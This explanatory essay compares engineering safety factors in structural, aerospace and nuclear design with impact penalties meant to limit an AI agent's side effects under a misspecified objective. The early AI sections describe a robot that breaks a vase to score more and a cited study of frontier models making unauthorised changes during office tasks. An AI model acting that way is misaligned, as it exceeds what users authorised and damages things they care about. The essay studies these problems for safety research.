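# Engineering safety factors and design margins as a model for limiting an AI's impact

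## What is a safety factor, and why compare an AI's impact penalty to one?

A safety factor is the load a design can bear divided by the load its designers expect it to bear. If engineers expect a beam to carry 10 tonnes and build it to carry 20, its safety factor is 2. Engineers in many disciplines keep this kind of reserve because loads and materials vary and because their calculations may be wrong.

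Some researchers in AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm) have proposed a similar reserve for AI agents, which are programs that choose and take actions to pursue a goal. The agent would lose points in proportion to how much its actions change the world. This deduction, called an impact penalty, is meant to limit the damage when the goal is wrong. The similarity to a safety factor is easy to overstate, and judging it requires care about what engineers mean by their terms.

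### Factors and margins

In *Factors of safety*, Dr. Drang (2025), an engineer with a doctorate in structural reliability, gives the simple example of a one-inch wire rope that breaks at 103,400 pounds and holds up 20,000. Dividing the breaking load by the actual load gives a safety factor of about 5.2. The units cancel, so the factor is the same in metric units. At a factor of 1, the rope would be carrying its breaking load.

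The safety margin measures the same reserve in a different way. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, treat it as a difference, so the beam's margin is 20 minus 10, or 10 tonnes. *Allowable Stresses and Loads*, a set of university course notes, gives the other common version, the safety factor minus one, usually written as a percentage, which is 100 per cent for the beam. A difference is the more natural measure where there is no load to divide by. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives the example of the minimum distance that air traffic controllers keep between aircraft.

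Aerospace engineers have a further usage that can mislead an outsider. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) counts the margin only after the required factor:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{\text{allowable load}}{\text{limit load} \times \text{required factor}} - 1$$

The limit load is the largest load that designers expect in service. For a beam that can carry a load of 20 and has a limit load of 10, a required safety factor of 1.4 gives a margin of 20 / (10 × 1.4) − 1, or about 43 per cent. If the required factor is 2, the margin is zero, although the beam can still carry twice the largest load expected. For the comparison with AI, the simpler definition of margin, the safety factor minus one, is enough.

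### One factor for each way of failing

The rope has basically one way to fail, but a beam has several. Engineers call these failure mechanisms or failure modes, and each has its own safety factor. Dr. Drang's list for a beam under a vertical load includes bending so far that it does not spring back, rolling over sideways (which tall, thin beams are prone to), crumpling in one slender part, and breaking at the bolts or welds that hold it in place.

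Saying that a beam has "a factor of 2" is incomplete, because each way it can fail has its own factor. Suppose a beam meant to carry 10 tonnes would bend permanently at 20 tonnes, roll sideways at 14, and shear its bolts at 12. Its factors are then 2, 1.4 and 1.2, and it comes down at 12 tonnes. Standards such as NASA's *Strength and Life Assessment Requirements for Liquid Fueled Space Propulsion System Engines* (2025) set separate minimums, in this case 1.10 against yielding in a metal part and 1.40 against outright failure of the same part.

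Engineers can therefore calculate a safety factor only for a failure mechanism they have thought of. The steel they add against bending may also help against a mechanism nobody has identified, or it may not.

### Risk and uncertainty

Decision theorists distinguish risk from uncertainty. Under risk, a person knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes but not which will occur, as at a roulette table. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown or too vague to use, and sometimes the possible outcomes are unknown too. Hansson's example of uncertainty is choosing between two dinner parties.

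Hansson admits that, strictly speaking, almost nothing outside a casino is pure risk, so an engineer who treats a problem as risk has chosen to simplify it. The distinction between risk and uncertainty is still useful. Once engineers have tested enough samples of a steel, its variation begins to look like risk, but how people will behave around a new design remains uncertain. Hansson notes that drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later, and no one could have given that a meaningful probability at the design stage. Some decision theorists hold that probabilities can express all ignorance. Varshney and Alemzadeh report that view but keep the distinction.

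The distinction between risk and uncertainty matters here because engineers can, in principle, calculate a reserve against risk but not one against uncertainty. Hansson counts five sources of failure that safety factors are meant to cover, including heavier loads than foreseen and mechanisms that nobody knew about. The practice interests people who worry about AI because it is meant to cover even the sources that can't be quantified.

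### A robot with the wrong goal

Suppose designers want a robot to quickly fetch a box from the far side of a room. They give it 10 points on delivery and take off one point for each second of the trip. The robot can go round a table, which takes 4 seconds, or straight across, which takes 2 seconds but breaks a vase. Going round earns 6 points and going straight earns 8, so a robot that maximises its points breaks the vase.

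The AI worked as built, but its scoring rule left out the vase, which the designers cared about. A goal that differs in this way from what its designers want is called a misspecified objective. The example combines an AI that makes a huge mess as it sprints across a room, from Turner and Multicore's *Impact Regularization*, with the vase from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016).

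Penalising the robot for breaking vases would protect the vases, but it might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that designers can identify and penalise every such disruption. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, make the same point about much more capable systems. An AI told to cure a person's cancer could satisfy that goal by killing the patient, so the designer adds a rule against killing, then one against imprisoning people, and so on, and the list has to grow with the AI's power. Arbital's *Low impact* adds that a list of forbidden effects covers only the effects it names, which is a weakness if the AI later gains the ability to affect things the designers never considered.

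Current AI agents have a milder version of this problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and checked for changes the user had not authorised. Such changes occurred in 15.2 per cent of all runs, and in 12.8 per cent of runs where the model achieved what the user asked for. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, but it still averaged 8.4 per cent on unambiguous tasks with a trap built into them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have studied the problem under several names, including side-effect avoidance and reversibility.

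### The penalty

An impact penalty drops the list. The designer keeps the flawed objective and tells the agent to choose the plan that maximises

$$\text{utility}(\text{plan}) - \frac{\text{impact}(\text{plan})}{R}$$

Utility is the plan's score under the objective as written. Impact is how much the plan changes the world, by some general measure that need not mention specific objects such as vases. R is the impact allowance. The agent will accept up to R units of impact for each extra point of utility, so an agent with a larger R will accept more impact for the same gain.

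Suppose the impact measure assigns 2 to the trip around the table, during which the robot nudges a chair, and 10 to the dash that breaks the vase. The robot then behaves differently at each of three settings of R.

| Plan | Utility | Impact | Score at R = 0.25 | Score at R = 1 | Score at R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Go round the table | 6 | 2 | −2 | **4** | 5.8 |
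| Go straight across | 8 | 10 | −32 | −2 | **7** |

At 0.25 the robot is useless, and at 10 it might as well have no penalty. The careful route wins for any R between one third and 4. A designer who picks 1 could therefore have set R almost three times too low or almost four times too high without changing what the robot does, which already looks something like an engineer's margin. (How wide that range is for an agent with a great many plans, and what a designer can prove about it in advance, is a harder matter.)

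The notation varies between authors. Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's goal as U = u − μR, where R is the penalty itself and μ replaces the 1/R used in other versions. They also cap u, so that an enormous gain cannot offset the penalty for an enormous impact. More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) builds on a version that uses a weight λ in place of 1/R and assumes that the reward is "potentially misspecified by the designer".

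This leaves open how to measure impact, which is difficult. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that everything an AI does or does not do changes the future in some way, down to the arrangement of particles. Penalizing a robot for any change from the room's starting state would also fail, because the robot would try to stop other people from moving the furniture. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the future with the one that would have followed if the robot had stood still, but they note that whether a spinning fan counts as constant or always changing could still depend on how the room is described. Another approach, which Overman and Bayati adapt, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals.

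### Why compare the two

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, reports that several writers regard AI safety as continuous with safety engineering, though it finds this idea too narrow as a definition of the field. Varshney and Alemzadeh have applied the safety reserve directly to machine learning. They consider a model that will meet data unlike its training data, in some respect the designer cannot pin down. For each possibility, they compare the model's expected error with that of the best model that could have been built knowing the truth. They then choose the model for which the worst-case ratio of the two errors, or the worst-case difference between them, is smallest. The ratio corresponds to a safety factor and the difference to a margin. This reserve covers an unknown that the designer can at least write down as a variable, whereas an impact penalty is meant to cover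 more.

An engineer knows that the model of a beam leaves things out, and a robot's designer knows the same about the robot's objective. Neither can list what is missing, because they would already have added anything they could list. So both add a coarse margin that should help whatever the error turns out to be, spare strength for the beam and restraint for the robot. The margin reduces performance even when the model was right. The robot loses two seconds, and an aircraft carries extra weight. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, estimate that using a factor of 1.4 rather than 1.5 saves about 4 per cent of an aircraft's structural weight. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* describes the same trade-off in trees, where a stem with a large reserve of strength withstands storms but may lose the competition for light to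 taller, slimmer neighbours.

This is the comparison at its best, and I think it is a good one as far as it goes.

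## How do designers of bridges, aircraft and reactors set their margins?

Structural, aerospace and nuclear engineers all keep a reserve, but in different places. Designers of buildings and bridges started with one large safety factor and later split it into smaller ones for particular loads and materials. Aircraft designers kept a single factor and made it small. Nuclear engineers list possible accidents, set limits that the reactor must stay within during each one, and build much of the reserve into the calculation that checks those limits. In all three fields, engineers mostly adopted margins that had already worked and trimmed them as they learned more, rather than deriving them from first principles.

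### Structures

According to Stromeyer's *Factor of Safety* (1914), engineers adopted the phrase "factor of safety" in the early nineteenth century, when iron structures were new, partly to reassure the people who would use them. Among engineers it meant only the "measure of our ignorance". Sir William Fairbairn seems to have argued for a factor of 7. In 1849 a British Royal Commission asked several bridge designers what factor they recommended, and their answers ranged from 3 to 7. The commission chose 6, at least according to the lecturer in *1849-1850 Royal Commission bridge safety factor study*.

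Later in the century engineers chose safety factors by material and type of load. *Safe Or Working Stresses For Cast Iron Wrought Iron And Steel*, which collects the recommendations of eminent engineers, gives a wrought-iron girder a factor of 3 under a dead load (a weight that stays put) and 6 under a live load (one that moves or varies). Its factors for cast-iron pillars start at 6 and rise to 10 where something may strike them from the side. W. J. M. Rankine put the factor for steam pressure at 8. *Modern Steam Practice* reports his estimate along with the objection that wrought iron keeps its strength at the temperatures inside a working boiler, so such a large factor seemed unnecessary.

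Schumann, in *Formulas and Tables*, an American handbook of 1873, told engineers to multiply each part of a mixed load by its own factor and add the results. For cast iron, the factors were 3 to 4 for a steady load and 6 to 8 for a moving one. Using the higher factors, a beam carrying 10 tonnes of steady load and 5 tonnes of moving load needs a strength of 10 × 4 + 5 × 8, or 80 tonnes. Modern codes work similarly.

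Part of the gap between steady and moving loads turned out to have a physical cause. August Wöhler, who ran the locomotives of a Prussian state railway, showed by experiment that metal can break under a load it has already carried many thousands of times, an effect engineers call fatigue. Before his tests, engineers had hardly begun to measure this effect, and a large factor on moving loads had been compensating for it. Wöhler related the stress in a part to the number of repetitions it would survive, so designers could set the working stress a chosen factor below the measured curve. *Constant life diagrams* (Sendeckyj, 2001) traces one family of fatigue design charts back to curves that engineers fitted to his data.

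#### The reliability index

A single safety factor does not account for variation in load and strength. According to TU Delft's *Probabilistic Design*, a fixed factor works well when engineers know the load and the strength precisely, neither changes, and the consequences of failure are negligible. Few bridges meet those conditions. According to the FESI Bulletin (2018), some engineers proposed in the 1920s to design from the means and variances of the quantities involved. In the 1940s, others gave the safety factor a statistical basis.

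The usual measure that came out of this work is the reliability index, written β (beta). For a load and a strength that vary independently, it is

$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2}}$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the mean strength and the mean load, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_S$ are their standard deviations. The top line is the average safety margin. The bottom line is the standard deviation of that margin, because the variances of independent quantities add. So β counts how many standard deviations lie between the average margin and zero, where the structure fails. If load and strength both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the probability of failure follows directly from β.

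Two designs each have a mean load of 100 and a mean strength of 200. In one, both quantities have a standard deviation of 20, so the reliability index is 100 / √(400 + 400), or 3.54. In the other, both have a standard deviation of 40, so the index is 1.77.

| | Less scatter | More scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Mean load | 100 | 100 |
| Mean strength | 200 | 200 |
| Standard deviation of each | 20 | 40 |
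| Safety factor (ratio of means) | 2 | 2 |
| Reliability index β | 3.54 | 1.77 |
| Probability of failure | about 2 in 10,000 | about 4 in 100 |

Both designs have a safety factor of 2, yet one is nearly 200 times as likely to fail as the other. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) gives 10 to the power −β as a quick estimate of the failure probability for β between 1 and 4. For a first impression, this puts the probability at about 3 in 10,000 for the first design and a little under 2 in 100 for the second.

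Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005), in *Structural Reliability Methods*, note that if strength follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 per cent of its mean, β stays below 4 however large the mean is. This happens because a normal distribution gives some probability to negative strength, which is physically impossible. Other distributions avoid this problem, but the result then depends on which one the engineer chooses.

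#### Partial factors

Most structural engineers never calculate β for an ordinary building. They use partial factors, which split the reserve into pieces. The engineer starts with a characteristic value, a deliberately pessimistic figure, for each quantity. This is typically a strength that 95 per cent of samples exceed and, for a varying load, often one with a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in any year. The engineer then divides the strength by one factor, multiplies each load by another, and checks that the reduced strength is at least as large as the increased load.

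Characteristic values distinguish the two designs in the table. With a standard deviation of 20, the characteristic strength is about 167 and the characteristic load about 141, which leaves some room for partial factors. With a standard deviation of 40, they are 134 and 182, so the design fails the check before the engineer applies any factor. Ditlevsen and Madsen quantified the benefit of using characteristic values for a fixed β of 4. When the scatter in load and strength rises from 10 to 15 per cent, the required ratio of mean strength to mean load rises from 1.84 to 2.76. The required ratio between characteristic values rises only from 1.27 to 1.59, so a code can use one set of factors for a wider range of structures.

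American codes use a close relative called load and resistance factor design. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, give its general form:

$$\phi R_n \ge \sum_k \gamma_k Q_k$$

Here $R_n$ is the nominal strength, φ is a factor below 1 that reduces it, and each load $Q_k$ has its own factor γ. For a steel bar in tension, φ is 0.90 against permanent stretching and 0.75 against breaking. Breaking gives less warning, so it has the larger margin. A common load combination multiplies the dead load by 1.2 and the live load by 1.6.

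A bar that carries 40 tonnes of dead load and 30 of live load must have a nominal strength against stretching of at least (48 + 48) / 0.9, or about 107 tonnes, which is 1.52 times the total load. If the same 70 tonnes consisted of 10 dead and 60 live, the bar would need 120 tonnes, or 1.71 times the total. The code requires more steel in the second case because more of the load is live, and engineers predict live loads badly. The code also lets the engineer add only half the snow load on the roof when a floor is carrying its full live load, because the two extremes are unlikely to coincide.

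Attaching factors to the individual quantities also fixes a problem with the single factor that is unrelated to scatter. Ditlevsen and Madsen show that the size of the single factor depends on how the engineer describes the problem. In a concrete beam under compression, the engineer can measure the bending forces about different axes, and moving the axis adds the same amount to the load and to the resistance. If the load is 10 and the resistance is 20, the factor is 2. If 30 is added to both, the same beam has a factor of 1.25. Only a factor of exactly 1, the point of failure, is the same under every description. A code that specifies a factor of 2 must therefore also specify the formula for calculating it.

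#### Where the values come from

Code committees chose their safety factors mainly by calibration, adjusting the new factors until they reproduced designs that engineers already trusted. Ditlevsen and Madsen describe the rule behind successive revisions, which was that the new code should give largely the same dimensions as the old one for typical structures. Denmark wrote the first consistent code of partial factors on this basis in the 1950s. The justification is that society has seen how existing buildings perform and has not demanded a change, so current practice must be close to a reasonable balance of cost and safety. This modest argument covers only new structures that resemble the old ones.

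The American committees that calibrated steel design chose a β of 3.0 for beams and columns and 4.5 for the connections between them. Larsen and Raju say the work for steel buildings took seven years. The American load standard also varies its targets with the consequences of failure. It allows a failure probability of about 1 in 8,000 a year for structures that pose little risk to people and give way gradually, and 1 in 10 million a year for essential facilities and structures whose collapse would endanger a community.

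When a committee calibrates partial factors, it can usually fix two of them as it likes and adjust the others to produce the same structures. The Danish committee used this freedom to set the factor on permanent loads to 1. An individual partial factor therefore does not measure the uncertainty in one quantity, and the factors are meaningful only as a set.

European countries share a set of structural standards, the Eurocodes, but each sets some of the values itself. Markova, Sousa and colleagues, in *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes*, use the reliability index, β, to express how safe the resulting structures are. Taken literally, a β of 3.0, the American target for beams, means a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000, and a β of 4.5 means about 3 in a million. Larsen and Raju treat β as a relative measure for comparing designs. Engineers have long disputed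 whether such probabilities should be believed at all. Ditlevsen and Madsen quote C. A. Cornell, a pioneer of the field, who suggested in 1975 that the codes might be no more than "rules for a game" that capture enough of reality to prevent bad practice.

The Eurocode partial factors are still changing. *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design* recommends a lower factor on self-weight for materials that vary little and a slightly higher one on wind and snow. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers glass and fibre-reinforced polymers, for which engineers have much less experience to calibrate against. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes an ongoing discussion about the target reliability for the second generation of the standards.

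These calculations cover only hazards that somebody has put into the model. Vrouwenvelder separates those from hazards that engineers know in principle but overlook, and from hazards nobody foresees. For the last two kinds, engineers still rely on other tools, such as quality control and designing a structure so that local damage does not bring down the whole. Partial factors refined the part of the old safety factor that dealt with risk, but the part that dealt with uncertainty is harder to find in them.

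### Aircraft and spacecraft

An aircraft designer works out the limit load, which is the largest load expected over the fleet's lifetime, and multiplies it by the required safety factor to get the ultimate load. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending and the ultimate load without breaking. American regulations set the factor at 1.5 for airliners, so a wing whose limit load is 100 tonnes must hold 150 tonnes.

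#### Where 1.5 came from

Early aircraft designers used larger safety factors. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history for the US Air Force, quotes a 1900 letter in which Wilbur Wright told his father that he was building his machine to sustain about five times his own weight. By the 1920s engineers generally assumed a factor of about 2, but only loosely. The army specified the load at which an aircraft might break, and nothing stopped pilots from flying close to that load. In a 1924 test, James Doolittle pulled up so sharply that the aircraft bore 7.8 times its own weight. Its designers had built it to bear 8.5 times, which left a factor of about 1.1.

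Flight tests reported in 1930 did little to settle how large the safety factor should be. Engineers found that the loads on the tail of a PW-9 fighter were about two-thirds of the design loads. One report assumed that the right factor was 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low. Another report assumed a factor of 1.5 and found that the same measurements supported it. Muller and Schmid point out that each report's conclusion followed from the factor it had assumed.

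The lower number was adopted because pilots were flying at two-thirds of the design load, and sometimes more, and their aircraft were coming back undamaged. Setting the working maximum at two-thirds of the ultimate load gives a safety factor of 1.5. The Air Corps applied this factor to tails in 1930 and to aircraft in general in March 1934. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps structural specification of 1936, later said the number originated as an opinion about what was representative of flight operations. Modlin and Zipay agree that nobody could have supported 1.5 statistically at the time.

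Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, reject many engineers' belief that the factor of 1.5 came from the ratio between the stress that breaks aluminium and the stress that permanently stretches it. The Air Corps had already adopted 1.5 for tails when it began using the aluminium alloy with that ratio, and other common materials of the time had ratios from 1.25 to 1.85.

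#### What it covers

Zipay and co-authors, all NASA engineers, wrote their paper because colleagues kept misunderstanding the safety factor. They say it covers loads above the limit load, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. It does not cover mistakes in the stress analysis, poor design, variation in the strength of the metal or manufacturing errors. They regard it as luck if the spare strength saves an aircraft with a badly drilled hole.

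Others have read the factor more broadly. In 1939 the head of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps engineering centre, seriously considered lowering it because newer alloys had a smaller gap between stretching and breaking. He dropped the idea after hearing the case for keeping it, which Muller and Schmid reproduce. The argument was that the factor allowed for many uncertainties, including fatigue and inaccurate stress analysis, and might even help an aircraft hit by shellfire.

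The two accounts disagree about whether the safety factor covers analysis errors. The narrow reading, that it does not, is the better rule for an engineer at work, since anyone who counts on the factor to absorb mistakes has used up the reserve before the aircraft flies. But the extra steel or aluminium adds strength whatever the reason for including it, and in 1939 the broader reading helped to keep it in designs.

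Loads above the limit do occur. Zipay and colleagues list seven airliners that broke up in the air between 1963 and 1991, most of them in storms or severe turbulence. They also describe aircraft that survived, including a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes in 1985, with forces of up to 5 g, before the captain recovered control.

#### Why spacecraft use 1.4

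The lower figure for spacecraft comes from a study for the booster of the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a military spaceplane that never flew. To save weight, the engineers chose a factor of 1.4 against breaking. They added a factor of 1.1 against permanent stretching because they were unsure how large pressurised tanks would behave. NASA's programmes later adopted the 1.4 but lowered the 1.1 to 1.0. In the early 1990s, a working group from across the agency agreed on 1.4 as the minimum for metal structures on both crewed and uncrewed craft, based on its members' judgment.

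Lowering the safety factor below 1.5 saves less weight than managers tend to hope. Zipay and colleagues use a formula fitted to aluminium aircraft of 1930 to 1950, in which structural weight varies with the factor raised to the power 0.604. By that formula, lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.25 would save 10.5 per cent of the structural weight.

They also give a deliberately simple illustration of how a lower factor raises the risk. It assumes that loads follow a normal distribution, that the limit load is three standard deviations above the mean, and that every structure breaks at exactly its ultimate load. With a factor of 1.5, failure requires a load 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about 3 in a million. With a factor of 1.4, the threshold is 4.2 standard deviations and the probability is about 13 in a million. Cutting the factor by 7 per cent therefore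 makes failure roughly four times as likely. The absolute figures mean little under such assumptions, but they show how steeply the risk rises.

#### Why such low factors are tolerable

The safety factor of 1.4, which would alarm a building designer, is applied on top of other reserves. The limit load is already an extreme value. For crewed spacecraft, engineers commonly simulate a launch many times and set the limit load at the level that 99.87 per cent of the simulations stay below. They also assume a metal strength that nearly all samples exceed. Someone who compared 1.4 with a factor calculated from average loads and strengths would badly underestimate the reserve.

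The factor depends just as much on whether engineers have tested a real article under load. Programmes have required much higher factors for untested structures, such as 2.0 for parts of the Hubble Space Telescope and 3.0 for the launch shroud of the Skylab space station. Zipay and colleagues complain that 2.0 then became an informal rule that engineers used as an excuse to skip tests. They trace the rule partly to an early Space Shuttle agreement that covered only small changes to payloads already tested to their ultimate loads. They insist that a high factor will not save a structure whose designers misunderstood how the load travels through it.

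If a pilot exceeds an aircraft's limit load, mechanics can also inspect it and repair any damage before the next flight. Spacecraft can rarely be inspected or repaired after lift-off, as Larsen and Raju note, and engineers know their operating conditions less well. NASA compensated for the lower factor partly by controlling the load. Shuttle engineers updated the flight software on launch day to suit the winds, and flight rules restricted how the vehicle could manoeuvre on re-entry. Unlike spare metal, this margin depends on people continuing to keep the load down.

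#### The proposal to split the factor

Larsen and Raju want aerospace engineers to adopt the load and resistance factors that civil engineers use. Using a single factor for every load adds unnecessary weight where loads are well known and may leave too little margin where they are poorly known. The Space Shuttle programme partly moved away from a single factor when it lightened the external fuel tank. Its engineers classed steady thrust, steady acceleration and weight as highly predictable and gave them a factor of 1.25, keeping 1.4 for the other loads. Where three-quarters of the load was predictable, the combined factor was 0.75 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 1.4, or about 1.29. The lower factor and other changes together took 6,000 pounds off the tank.

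Larsen and Raju think current practice lacks only calibration, since engineers already treat loads and material strengths statistically before they apply the factor. Calibration needs a target reliability, and when they wrote, NASA had set none for structural failure, so a committee would first have to decide how often a structure may fail. The committee would also have far fewer flights to learn from than civil engineers have buildings. They observe that a 1977 survey of the subject still described the practice of their own day, 38 years later.

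### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers can't overload a reactor to see where it breaks, and regulators can't wait for a statistical record of large accidents. Engineers therefore work from a design basis, the list of events and loads that a plant must withstand, including equipment faults, pipe breaks, earthquakes and floods. For natural hazards, the design criteria of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) require designers to start from the most severe event in the historical record for the area. Designers must then add a margin for the limited accuracy and quantity of the data and the short period they cover. The law requires this margin but doesn't specify its size.

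#### The limits on emergency cooling

The best-known American example concerns a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the reactor core's cooling water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps producing heat in the fuel, at first several per cent of full power. Emergency pumps must get water back to the core before the cladding, the thin metal tubes that hold the fuel, fails. Designers must consider breaks of many sizes, up to one that completely severs the largest pipe.

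The NRC's rule, 10 CFR 50.46, sets the limits. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the commission to revise its regulations wholesale and to issue the final rules within 18 months, a period that ended in November 2026. The order did not itself alter the cooling limits. When he signed it, the rule required the calculated results of every such accident to meet five conditions:

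- The cladding gets no hotter than 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C).
- Oxidation consumes no more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The reaction between cladding and steam produces no more than 1 per cent of the hydrogen that it would if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
- The core keeps a shape that water can still cool.
- Cooling continues for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires it.

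The temperature limit lies well below the cladding's melting point, which is above 1,800 °C. Regulators chose it in 1973 because hot zirconium, the main metal in the cladding, reacts with steam and becomes brittle before it melts, and brittle tubes may shatter when cold water reaches them. The reserve in the rule therefore has two parts, one between the calculated temperature and the limit, and the other between the limit and the temperature at which the fuel would fall apart. The regulator controls the second part, so a plant owner cannot use it up by refining the calculations.

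#### Pessimistic calculation

The rule offers two ways to show that a plant meets the limits. The older one follows Appendix K to the same regulations, which prescribes pessimistic assumptions. The analyst must take the decay heat from a 1971 standard and add 20 per cent. The analyst must also assume that the reactor was running at 102 per cent of its licensed power, to allow for instrument error, and that the most damaging single failure in the emergency cooling equipment has already happened. Once the fuel has lost efficient contact with boiling water in the first phase of the accident, the analyst may not assume that the contact returns during that phase, even if the calculated conditions would allow it.

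Each assumption adds some reserve, but the total is hard to determine. The calculated temperature does not predict what would happen in an accident, so the difference between it and 2,200 °F does not directly measure safety. According to guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), pessimistic assumptions can also produce an unrealistic sequence of events and hide important phenomena. Operators who train on that sequence may then expect the wrong events in a real accident.

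In 2000 the NRC allowed plant owners to reduce the 2 per cent power margin if they could show that their instruments were accurate enough. Many installed better flow meters and raised their plants' output by up to nearly 2 per cent. This was legitimate, because measuring power more precisely reduces the margin needed for measurement error. It also shows that when a margin has commercial value, people will look for ways to use it.

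#### Best estimate plus uncertainty

Since 1988 the rule has allowed a second approach, which engineers call best estimate plus uncertainty. The analyst uses the most realistic model available, compares it with experiments, estimates the uncertainty in the result, and shows a high probability that the plant stays within the limits. Under NRC guidance from 1989, a probability of 95 per cent is high enough.

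One common way to do it is to run the computer model many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs, such as the decay heat or the size of the break, at random from their estimated ranges. Analysts use a statistical result from the 1940s to work out how many runs they need. Suppose the analyst wants a temperature that at least 95 per cent of all possible runs would stay below. The chance that a single run falls in that lower 95 per cent is 0.95, so the chance that all of *n* runs do is 0.95 to the power *n*, which is just under 5 per cent for 59 runs. The analyst can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the hottest of 59 runs is at or above that temperature. If even that run is under 2,200 °F, the plant passes. The number of runs does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs, which is useful when a model has dozens of them.

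Compared with Appendix K, this method shows how large the margin is, and the margin is usually larger. It has the same weakness as the reliability index in bridge design, because the 95 per cent covers only the uncertainties that the analyst included, and anything the model leaves out is missing from all 59 runs.

The 17 per cent limit on oxidation had a gap of this kind. Later tests showed that cladding absorbs hydrogen during years of normal operation, which makes it brittle at lower levels of oxidation than the regulators had assumed in 1973. The NRC proposed a replacement rule in 2014 to account for the hydrogen, but had not adopted one by the time of the 2025 order.

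#### Cliff edges

A margin stated as a ratio or a percentage is easiest to trust when things get worse gradually, as with a steel beam, which usually sags before it breaks. But in parts of a nuclear plant, a small change in conditions can cause an abrupt and severe change in the state of the plant, which engineers call a cliff-edge effect. The standard example is a flood that does no damage until it rises slightly above a protective wall, when it may reach the electrical equipment that all the cooling pumps depend on.

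The cladding also has a cliff edge, because its reaction with steam gives off heat, which speeds up the reaction. By the equation that Appendix K prescribes, cladding held at 1,304 °C oxidises about 1.6 times as much in a given time as cladding at the 1,204 °C limit. Somewhere above that limit, the reaction can supply heat faster than the remaining coolant removes it.

IAEA standards accordingly ask designers for enough margin to avoid cliff edges, so designers have to find out where those edges are. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, European regulators had plant operators estimate how far an earthquake or flood could exceed the design basis before the plant lost its essential functions. The answer depends on details such as the height of a doorway or the location of a battery room, so a general safety factor would not reveal it.

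The robot that fetches a box across a room also has a cliff edge, at an impact allowance of 4, where it starts to break the vase. The designer cannot tell from its behaviour at 3 or 3.9 that the edge is near.

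## What justifies a safety factor if its size cannot be calculated?

The aircraft factor of 1.5, like most of the others, came from practice rather than calculation. A critic can reasonably ask why engineers don't replace it with a calculated chance of failure. The usual answer is that any such calculation leaves out some ways structures fail, and that spare strength may help against those too. Engineers and philosophers have argued about this for more than sixty years, and the answer has held up fairly well, although it supports keeping some reserve much better than it supports any particular size.

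### The case for a probability

In *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962), the engineer A. M. Freudenthal argued that a safety factor is a statistical distribution. Strength varies from beam to beam and load varies from year to year, so the ratio of strength to load varies too. In his view, a factor of 2 is only a typical value of that ratio, such as its mean or median, and has no other engineering significance. The probability of failure is the share of the distribution below 1, where the load exceeds the strength. Freudenthal wanted this probability to replace the factor, or at least to count as the only rational measure of safety.

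In the earlier design with a factor of 2 and standard deviations of 20, one beam in twenty has an actual ratio below about 1.43. In the design with the same factor but standard deviations of 40, one in twenty is below about 1.05, which is close to collapse.

A probability of failure can also account for time and cost, which a single ratio leaves out. A structure that stands longer has more chances to fail, and Freudenthal considered designing for an infinite life as unrealistic as designing for zero probability of failure. For cost, the basic rule, as Vrouwenvelder gives it, is to minimise the cost of building plus the probability of failure times the cost of failure. Suppose a footbridge costs 1 million to build with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, or 1.03 million with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If a collapse would cost 50 million, the extra 30,000 cuts the expected loss from 50,000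 to 5,000 and is worth spending. Another 30,000 to reach 1 in 100,000 would save only 4,500, so it is not worth spending. A designer given only a required factor of 2 cannot make this comparison.

High factors may also lead to complacency. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that most structures never collapse, so engineers rarely learn how much reserve strength those structures had. Some engineers and members of the public then come to believe in absolute safety.

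### Five sources of failure

Hansson replies that variation is only part of what safety factors are for. Standard accounts of structural mechanics give them five sources of failure to cover:

1. Loads are higher than engineers foresaw.
2. Materials are worse than they foresaw.
3. Their theory of the failure mechanism is imperfect.
4. The structure fails by a mechanism nobody knew about.
5. Somebody makes a mistake, for instance in the design.

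Freudenthal's distributions describe the first two. The other three are errors in the theory or in its use, and engineers have no sample from which to estimate how often their current theory is wrong in ways they haven't noticed. Hansson adds that it is hard to see how a calculation could account for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

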